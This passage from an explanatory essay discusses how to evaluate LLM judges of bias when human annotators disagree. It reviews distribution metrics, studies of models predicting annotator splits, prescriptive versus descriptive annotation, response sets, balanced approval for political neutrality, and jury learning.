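The judge is right by the usual standard because it predicts the majority label. A second judge that predicts 45% and 55% gets the majority label wrong, but its distance from the actual split among people is only 0.15, so it describes that split more accurately than the first judge does.

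Small panels make even a perfect prediction look wrong. If 60% of a large annotator pool would call the emails biased, a random panel of five will often have two or four members who do. A judge that correctly predicts 60% would be off by 0.17 on average against such panels, and by about 0.06 against panels of 40. Researchers should therefore compare a judge's error with the average error a correct prediction would have at that panel size, rather than with zero.

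On a rating scale, total variation distance also ignores how far apart two scores are. If everyone rates a response 5, predicting all 4s gives the same distance as predicting all 1s. The Wasserstein distance, which Leonardelli and colleagues used for rating scales, multiplies each share of the predicted ratings by how far it has to move to match the actual ones, so the two errors would be 1 and 4.

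### How well models predict disagreement

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models what share of annotators would give a given label. They used five datasets on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. The models included ordinary chat models, with and without instructions to reason step by step, and DeepSeek-R1 models, which are trained with rewards for long reasoning that reaches a verifiably correct answer. When there are two labels, the paper's measure of error equals total variation distance.

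Ni and colleagues also calculated the variance of each text's labels, which is highest when people split evenly, and correlated it with the variance each model predicted. This tests whether a model can tell contested texts from clear ones. The table gives the results for hate speech, the task closest to bias. The first three rows are averages over models of different sizes that were given no examples. The last row is DeBERTa, a small language model that they trained on human labels.

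| Model | Distance, random posts | Distance, disputed posts | Correlation of variances, random posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models, direct answer | 0.229 | 0.233 | 0.362 |
| Chat models, step-by-step reasoning | 0.203 | 0.207 | 0.363 |
| Reasoning-trained models | 0.177 | 0.222 | 0.374 |
| DeBERTa, trained on human labels | 0.115 | 0.256 | 0.554 |

On disputed texts, the reasoning-trained models beat their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of matched comparisons across all five datasets. Ni and colleagues warn against replacing human annotators with such models where disagreement matters. They suggest that training on problems with one right answer leads models to predict that everyone will apply the instructions the same way, and a small sample of the models' reasoning supports this.

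The disputed texts are a poor test of the wider claim, though, because the researchers selected texts on which the minority made up between a third and a half of the annotators. Someone who predicted an even split for every text, without reading any, would never be off by more than 0.17. The chat models and reasoning models all had average errors larger than that.

Models that tend to predict disagreement everywhere therefore score better on this test. On random texts, where most people agree, the reasoning-trained models had the smaller distance in 62% of comparisons. For hate speech, DeBERTa was the best of the four on random posts and the worst on disputed ones. The results show that reasoning-trained models predict large splits too rarely, but not that they are worse in general at predicting how people will divide.

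In more than 90% of comparisons, asking a model directly what share of annotators would choose each label gave estimates closer to the actual shares than asking it ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. Repeated asking predicted the majority label better. Running one judge many times is therefore a poor substitute for a panel of people, because a judge that is confident of the majority view will keep giving it.

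This may partly explain the weak results in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Four models each labeled the emotions in 2,000 online comments 40 times, and the 40 answers for each comment were treated as a distribution over 28 labels. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the models' labels and people's was 0.45 to 0.59, compared with 0.30 for a small model trained on similar comments. The models' uncertainty about a comment correlated with people's at only 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for the trained model.

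Disagreement among annotators does not explain all of that divergence. Even on comments where all the annotators had chosen the same emotion, the four models' divergence was between 0.31 and 0.56, compared with 0.10 for the trained model. Qwen3-8B had the lowest overall divergence of the four, largely because it gave cautious answers such as "neutral", which avoid large errors. Inoshita and colleagues adjusted the models' answers using some of the human labels, which reduced the divergence by up to 14%, but all four still had much higher divergence than the trained model.

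A judge can predict a distribution perfectly and still be wrong about most of the people in it. Suppose six of ten annotators call the co-founder emails biased, and a judge also predicts six. If it predicts "biased" for the four who didn't call them biased and for only two of the six who did, the distance between the predicted and actual distributions is 0, but the judge is wrong about eight of the ten people. The three best teams in the LeWiDi competition predicted each annotator's label first and then combined the predictions into a distribution, which is possible only when the dataset records who gave each rating.

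## What can serve as a reference when annotators disagree

If 24 of 40 annotators call the two co-founder emails biased and 16 don't, a developer still has to decide what to check the judge against. It is tempting to say that bias is subjective, so any choice is as good as another. But the split alone doesn't show that, because it is compatible with three different claims:

- There is a right answer, and some annotators haven't found it. They may lack a fact that would change their minds, such as how often the chatbot offers women a smaller share when someone repeats the request.
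- The word "bias" covers several standards, and each has its own answer. The emails treat two users differently and fit a stereotype, yet the woman's draft arguably proposes the fairer split.
- There is no right answer, even for people who know all the facts and use the word in the same way.

People would disagree whichever of these claims is true, so disagreement can't prove there is no right answer. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people and models compare chatbot answers, makes the same point: "Disagreement alone does not establish subjectivity."

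Researchers can test the first two explanations by giving annotators the missing facts to see whether the ratings converge, and by replacing "biased" with a separate question for each standard. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, a workshop paper, distinguishes ambiguity, where an instruction gives too little context to tell what the speaker meant, from vagueness, where the concept itself is poorly defined. Its example of a vague concept is "stereotype".

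If people still disagree after both steps, the case that there is no right answer is stronger, but prejudice or a hard question could also explain the disagreement. Agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right either, since a panel whose members all hold the same stereotype may agree that nothing is wrong.

A developer can test a judge without settling this, as long as the reference is explicit enough for readers to know what agreement with it means.

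### Differences that need no opinion

Suppose researchers send the male and female versions of the co-founder request 100 times each and count the drafts that give the user more than a third of the company. If the count is 60 for the man and 40 for the woman, the gap is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 34. Anyone who repeats the count should get a similar result, whatever their views on gender. Researchers can compare refusal rates in the same way.

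The count doesn't show that the gap is unfair. Some differences are justified, such as a warning about pregnancy when a woman asks about the risks of a medicine. Opinion also affects what researchers choose to count, and a count of ownership shares would miss a condescending tone.

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) discusses an early 2024 experiment in which conversations with several language models made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Biden. Stray argues that this shift isn't by itself evidence of bias, because the models may have changed people's minds legitimately, by making good arguments, or illegitimately, by leaving out key information. A chatbot trained to have no effect on votes would have to avoid good arguments, and might lie to stop people from changing their minds.

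We can check how well a judge detects differences by using counts, where they exist, but we need a reference that reflects someone's standard of fairness to check how well it decides which differences are unfair.

### Where to draw the line

To turn human ratings into a yes/no reference, someone has to choose a cut-off. Suppose 10% of annotators flag one output as biased, 30% flag another and 60% flag a third. The last column of the table shows how a judge that flags only the third output would score.

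| An output counts as biased if | Biased outputs | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| a majority flags it | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| at least 20% flag it | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| anyone flags it | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Neither the annotators' answers nor the judge's change from row to row. The judge's accuracy is 100% or 33% depending on the choice of reference, so either figure is incomplete without the reference used.

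One way to choose a cut-off is to compare the costs of the two mistakes. Suppose that keeping an output does four units of harm to each person who finds it biased, while removing it does one unit of harm to each person who doesn't. If a share p of people find it biased, removal does less harm when

4p > 1 - p

which means when p is above 20%. If both harms were equal, the cut-off would be 50%, the majority rule. A majority vote therefore isn't a neutral default, since it treats the two kinds of harm as equal.

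Another problem with the "anyone" rule is that its result depends on the size of the panel. If 10% of the annotator pool would flag an output, a random panel of five has a 41% chance of including at least one such person, and a panel of 40 has a more than 98% chance. With five annotators, the "anyone" rule is identical to the 20% rule, because one flag is 20% of the panel.

### One definition for everyone

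A developer can avoid much of this disagreement by writing down what counts as bias and asking annotators to apply that definition. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call this prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views instead. The paper recommends choosing one of the two, because a dataset built without that choice can't show what people believe and doesn't apply any one belief consistently.

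They tested the difference on hate speech. Sixty annotators, randomly divided into three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

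People who were told to apply criteria but given only a short definition agreed with each other as little as people who gave their personal opinions, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on. Agreement rose only when people had detailed guidelines.

This is better evidence for guidelines than the small pilot by Ramineni and colleagues, because the annotators were newcomers and were randomly assigned their instructions. But the group with detailed guidelines never gave their own opinions, so the higher kappa doesn't show that they came to agree with the rule. It also doesn't show that the rule is a good one, since twenty people could apply a bad definition of bias just as consistently.

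A written definition has a clear advantage for testing a judge. If the judge and the annotators have the same guidelines and disagree, either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and the developer can find out which. Readers can also see the definition and object to it, which they can't do with the unstated standards of five crowd workers.

But no guidelines cover every case. Röttger and colleagues point out that even detailed legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation, and that the guidelines for Facebook's moderators ran to 300 pages. When the guidelines don't cover a case, annotators fall back on their own views. Whoever chooses the definition may also ignore the people it affects most. OpenAI's reference responses on political topics have the same strength and weakness.

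### Narrower questions

Researchers can ask annotators about the parts of bias instead of defining it. For the co-founder emails, they could ask which offers the user more, which sounds more confident, and whether the difference fits a common stereotype about women. People who disagree about bias might agree on all three.

Cao and colleagues tested this idea on answer quality. They distinguish perception, how someone compares two answers on attributes such as clarity or detail, from prioritization, how much weight someone gives each attribute when choosing the better answer. In a small study, seven people compared pairs of answers. On 21 pairs on which language-model judges had disagreed, two people agreed on the better answer 57.6% of the time, but they agreed on individual attributes 92.8% of the time.

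The researchers picked these cases by hand, with only two or three attributes for each, so 92.8% is probably higher than the figure for typical answers and attributes would be. The figures also leave out cases where someone gave no clear preference. This omission has little effect for the attributes, because about 94% of the possible comparisons between two people were usable.

The researchers asked 21 language-model judges to compare 50,013 pairs of answers on 87 attributes, showing each pair in both orders. They excluded two judges with severe position bias from the main analysis. When two of the remaining 19 judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one case, eight judges preferred one workout plan and 11 preferred the other, although all 19 found the same plan more specific.

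However, this counts only the 22% of comparisons in which both judges chose the same answer in both orders. When the researchers also counted "no clear direction" as an answer, the pattern reversed, with an average kappa of 0.425 on attributes and 0.491 on overall choices. The judges seldom contradicted each other about which answer had more of an attribute, but they often disagreed about whether there was a clear difference, which in many cases is the important question for a judge of bias.

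Some narrow questions were also hard. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time, compared with 91.5% for harmfulness. Questions of factual accuracy usually have a right answer, so judges seem to disagree here because some of them are wrong.

After collecting narrow judgments, a developer still has to decide how much each one counts. Cao and colleagues did this by fitting weights to existing labels, which raised the judges' average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0% without changing the models or their attribute judgments. Two organisations could use the same answers about the co-founder emails but weight them differently, and people could then see the disagreement in the weights and argue about it.

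### Labels people would accept

Most studies make annotators choose one label, even when they think more than one is reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking each annotator for a "response set" of every label they would accept.

Suppose ten annotators must choose between "biased" and "not biased", and six choose "not biased". In one panel, all ten are sure of their answers. In another, all ten think either label is defensible, and six happen to pick "not biased". Both panels produce the same data, but a judge that answers "biased" contradicts six people in the first panel and nobody in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that on an underspecified task, you can't determine annotators' response sets (the labels each finds defensible) from their single choices, even if nobody makes a mistake.

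This is a problem for testing judges because people and models may break such ties differently. If annotators tend to choose "not biased" when torn and a judge tends to choose "biased", the judge will get a low score without disagreeing with them about anything. In tests on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models, the usual method sometimes picked the wrong judge. In the worst case, the judge it selected performed 31% worse than the one selected with response sets.

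An early version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* uses a case study on toxic online comments to show how much can depend on the missing information. The dataset recorded only single choices, so the researchers had to assume how many annotators who hadn't chosen "toxic" would have accepted it. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of the annotators would accept that label. The table shows how often two judges' decisions matched the resulting reference.

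| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

Mistral Small goes from nearly always wrong to always right, though neither its answers nor the annotators' have changed. It probably called almost every comment toxic, and that label became correct for more comments as the assumed share of annotators who would accept it rose. If 20% of annotators choose "toxic" and 40% of the other 80% would accept it, 52% accept it and the comment passes the threshold for counting as toxic. Researchers who want to use response sets therefore need to collect them from annotators, because the ranking of judges can depend on the rate they assume.

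Response sets suit bias well, since many people could probably see the co-founder emails either way. But they also make a judge's task easier, because the judge can't be wrong when everyone accepts both labels. People may also accept a label too readily once they have seen a reason for it, as Hida and colleagues' annotators may have done, so it would be safer to collect the sets before showing anyone the judge's answer. Response sets also still need a cut-off for how many people must accept a label.

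### Approval from both sides

One possible reference for political slant, which Stray calls maximum equal approval, doesn't require agreement about where the centre is. By this standard, the best answer to a controversial question is the one that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, provided that the same percentage of each side approves. Stray compares the idea to Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy.

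In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) test the neutrality of answers by measuring each side's average approval of each answer, s₁ and s₂. They keep only the answers on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other answer raises one side's approval without lowering the other's. From these they choose the answer with the smallest gap, |s₁ - s₂|. Without the frontier, an answer that both sides disliked equally would count as perfectly neutral.

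The study had 7,434 American participants and covered 20 issues that depend mainly on values, such as gun control and abortion. The requests to the chatbots came from real Reddit posts, some neutral and some heavily charged. Five chatbots answered each request in their usual way, and GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced one with a paragraph from each. Participants stated their own position on an issue and then rated one answer without knowing which model had written it. The table gives their average agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree".

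| Answer | More conservative side | More liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Grok's usual answers had as small an average gap as the balanced ones, but both sides liked them less. The balanced answer was best by this standard on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other answer was best on more than three. Each side rated the balanced answer only about 0.06 lower than an answer that argued that side's case.

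Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides, though 0.60 is less than halfway from the midpoint to "agree". Some issues were also more difficult than the averages suggest. On abortion, the conservative side's approval fell by 26% when the answer was balanced instead of one-sided, and on moving police funding to social services, the liberal side's fell by 14%. Some people objected to balance itself, including one participant who wrote of a balanced answer, "There is no place for school vouchers, period."

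The wording of the question also affects how people rate balanced answers. When participants judged whether an answer was fair, they scored balanced answers at most 2% lower on average than answers arguing their own side. People apparently distinguish, at least a little, between what they like and what they consider fair, so a developer who asks about fairness will see a smaller drop in ratings for balanced answers than one who asks about approval.

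Equal approval is a good reference for slant on questions of value, because both sides have a say and the larger side can't outvote the smaller. It is less convincing elsewhere. An answer can please both sides and be false, which is why Stray and colleagues asked about carbon taxes and not about whether the climate is changing. They expect critics on each side to discourage false statements, but this remains a hypothesis. Both sides of an immigration debate might also approve an answer that demeans migrants, who may not be on either panel.

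*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that true neutrality is neither feasible nor universally desirable, partly because it is subjective. This objection applies less to equal approval than to most definitions, because equal approval measures what two groups think, not whether the answer is neutral from every point of view. But the result depends on who chose the sides. Participants often took a liberal position on one issue and a conservative position on another, so dividing them into liberals and conservatives would have given different groups.

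The sides are harder to identify for stereotypes. For the co-founder emails, they could be women and men, but women and men aren't opposed the way supporters and opponents of gun control are, and many women will disagree with each other about the emails.

### Keeping every rating

Perspectivism is the view that researchers should keep annotators' differing judgments as data instead of merging them into one label. The best argument for it is that merging can't be undone. Anyone with 40 individual ratings can calculate a majority, apply a 20% rule or look at one group's answers, but none of those ratings can be recovered from the majority label alone. The lost disagreement is often more than noise, since a majority label can hide a view that a minority consistently holds.

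If a judge calls the co-founder emails unbiased, a developer may still want to know how many users would object. Individual ratings can help estimate that, but a single label can't. Röttger and colleagues liken descriptive data to a detailed survey, which can help estimate how acceptable a model's answer would be to the people it affects.

Perspectivism, like a survey, needs enough respondents. By one estimate, capturing a representative range of beliefs about each item takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators from the right population. Sap and colleagues had 641 annotators, but for only 15 posts. If an item has only five ratings, from whoever was available, keeping them separate doesn't make them representative.

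Critics also object that some annotators are prejudiced or careless, and that keeping their ratings gives those ratings legitimacy they don't deserve. They argue that if people with more racist beliefs see less racism in anti-Black posts, a judge shouldn't learn to agree with those people.

A researcher can record that 30% of people see no racism in a post without treating this as a reason to leave the post up. Deleting those ratings would hide how common that view is. Carelessness is harder to deal with, because a single odd rating looks the same whether the annotator made a mistake or meant it. Attention checks and repeated items help, but researchers have to plan them from the start. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that without a specified right answer, low agreement can no longer show whether the annotators did a bad job.

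This reply works for describing opinion. Once the ratings decide something, someone has to choose whose count.

### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes explicit the choice of whose beliefs decide which comments a platform removes. The paper distinguishes this question from the usual one in research on fair algorithms, which concerns outcomes, such as whether the platform removes comments by Black and white users equally often. A platform could achieve that and still rely entirely on white annotators' idea of what is toxic.

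The method uses a model that has learned to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. It works as follows:

1. The developer chooses the make-up of a jury, for example six women and six men, divided equally among four racial groups.
2. The system picks annotators who fit, predicts each one's rating and averages the predictions.
3. It repeats this with 100 different juries of the same make-up and takes the median of their averages.

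The system can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the decision, so the developer can see how much the decision depends on who is on the jury.

To test the method on toxic comments, the researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries, and could analyse 16 of them. The moderators gave non-white people 2.9 times as much representation as in the original dataset, whose annotators were 74% white. The juries' results differed from a standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments on average. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time on these comments, compared with 37.2% on the rest.

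Giving more people a voice probably explains only part of the 13.6%, because the comparison changed both the make-up of the juries and the model. The new model predicted the chosen jurors' ratings much more accurately than the standard classifier did (an average error of 0.62 points instead of 1.05), so some decisions would probably have changed even with a jury that matched the original dataset. Running the new model with such a jury would show how many.

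Jury learning addresses the objection that groups aren't uniform by predicting individuals' ratings and showing the developer where each juror falls within their group, so a Black juror represents one person rather than all Black annotators. But the developer still chooses the jury's makeup by race, gender or politics, which often explain little of the variation in ratings. A jury with three Black members could give quite different verdicts depending on which three the system draws. Taking the median verdict of 100 juries gives a stable result but hides this variation unless the developer looks at the spread of verdicts.

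Prejudice is a more serious problem for a jury than for a survey. Gordon and colleagues say that if a developer selects racist jurors, the resulting model will be racist. They propose publishing the jury's make-up and letting outsiders try other juries, so that people can challenge the selection much as lawyers can challenge the removal of a juror in an American court. This seems better than a majority vote among unknown annotators, who may be just as prejudiced. But it doesn't guarantee a correct selection, and excluding jurors for their views on race requires the kind of moral judgment that some developers may hope to leave to the jury.

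The last objection is that a decision needs one answer. A platform has to keep a comment or remove it, and a developer has to release a chatbot or fix it. Perspectivists can accept this, because keeping each annotator's ratings doesn't prevent anyone from applying a decision rule to them later. But users also expect similar cases to get similar treatment, and a written policy may achieve that better than a panel whose views vary. Röttger and colleagues make this point about content moderation, where companies need models that apply their policy. Gordon and colleagues warn that a platform could use a jury of annotators to avoid taking a position, and argue that the platform remains responsible for its classifier's decisions.

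### What researchers should publish

All of these references depend on choices that readers can't see in an agreement score. Chehbouni and colleagues address many of these choices in a checklist of 45 questions on five cards. The questions cover what researchers are trying to evaluate, how they chose and validated the criteria, what the criteria miss, whose values they embed, and whether the concept should be evaluated at all. Filling in the checklist doesn't settle which values a developer should choose or make a judge accurate, but it would at least make vague answers easy to spot.

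Jha recommends two simpler habits: naming the annotator pool behind every agreement figure and keeping each annotator's labels. Neither takes much work if researchers plan for it, and keeping the labels lets others test a judge against a reference that its developer didn't choose.

Publishing individual ratings carries a risk for annotators. Traits such as sexual orientation can be useful for choosing a jury, but they are private, and Gordon and colleagues warn that someone could link the records to real people. Researchers can reduce this risk by giving each annotator a code number and publishing only broad categories of traits, or none at all. Readers could still tell from the code numbers alone whether six flags came from six people or from one.
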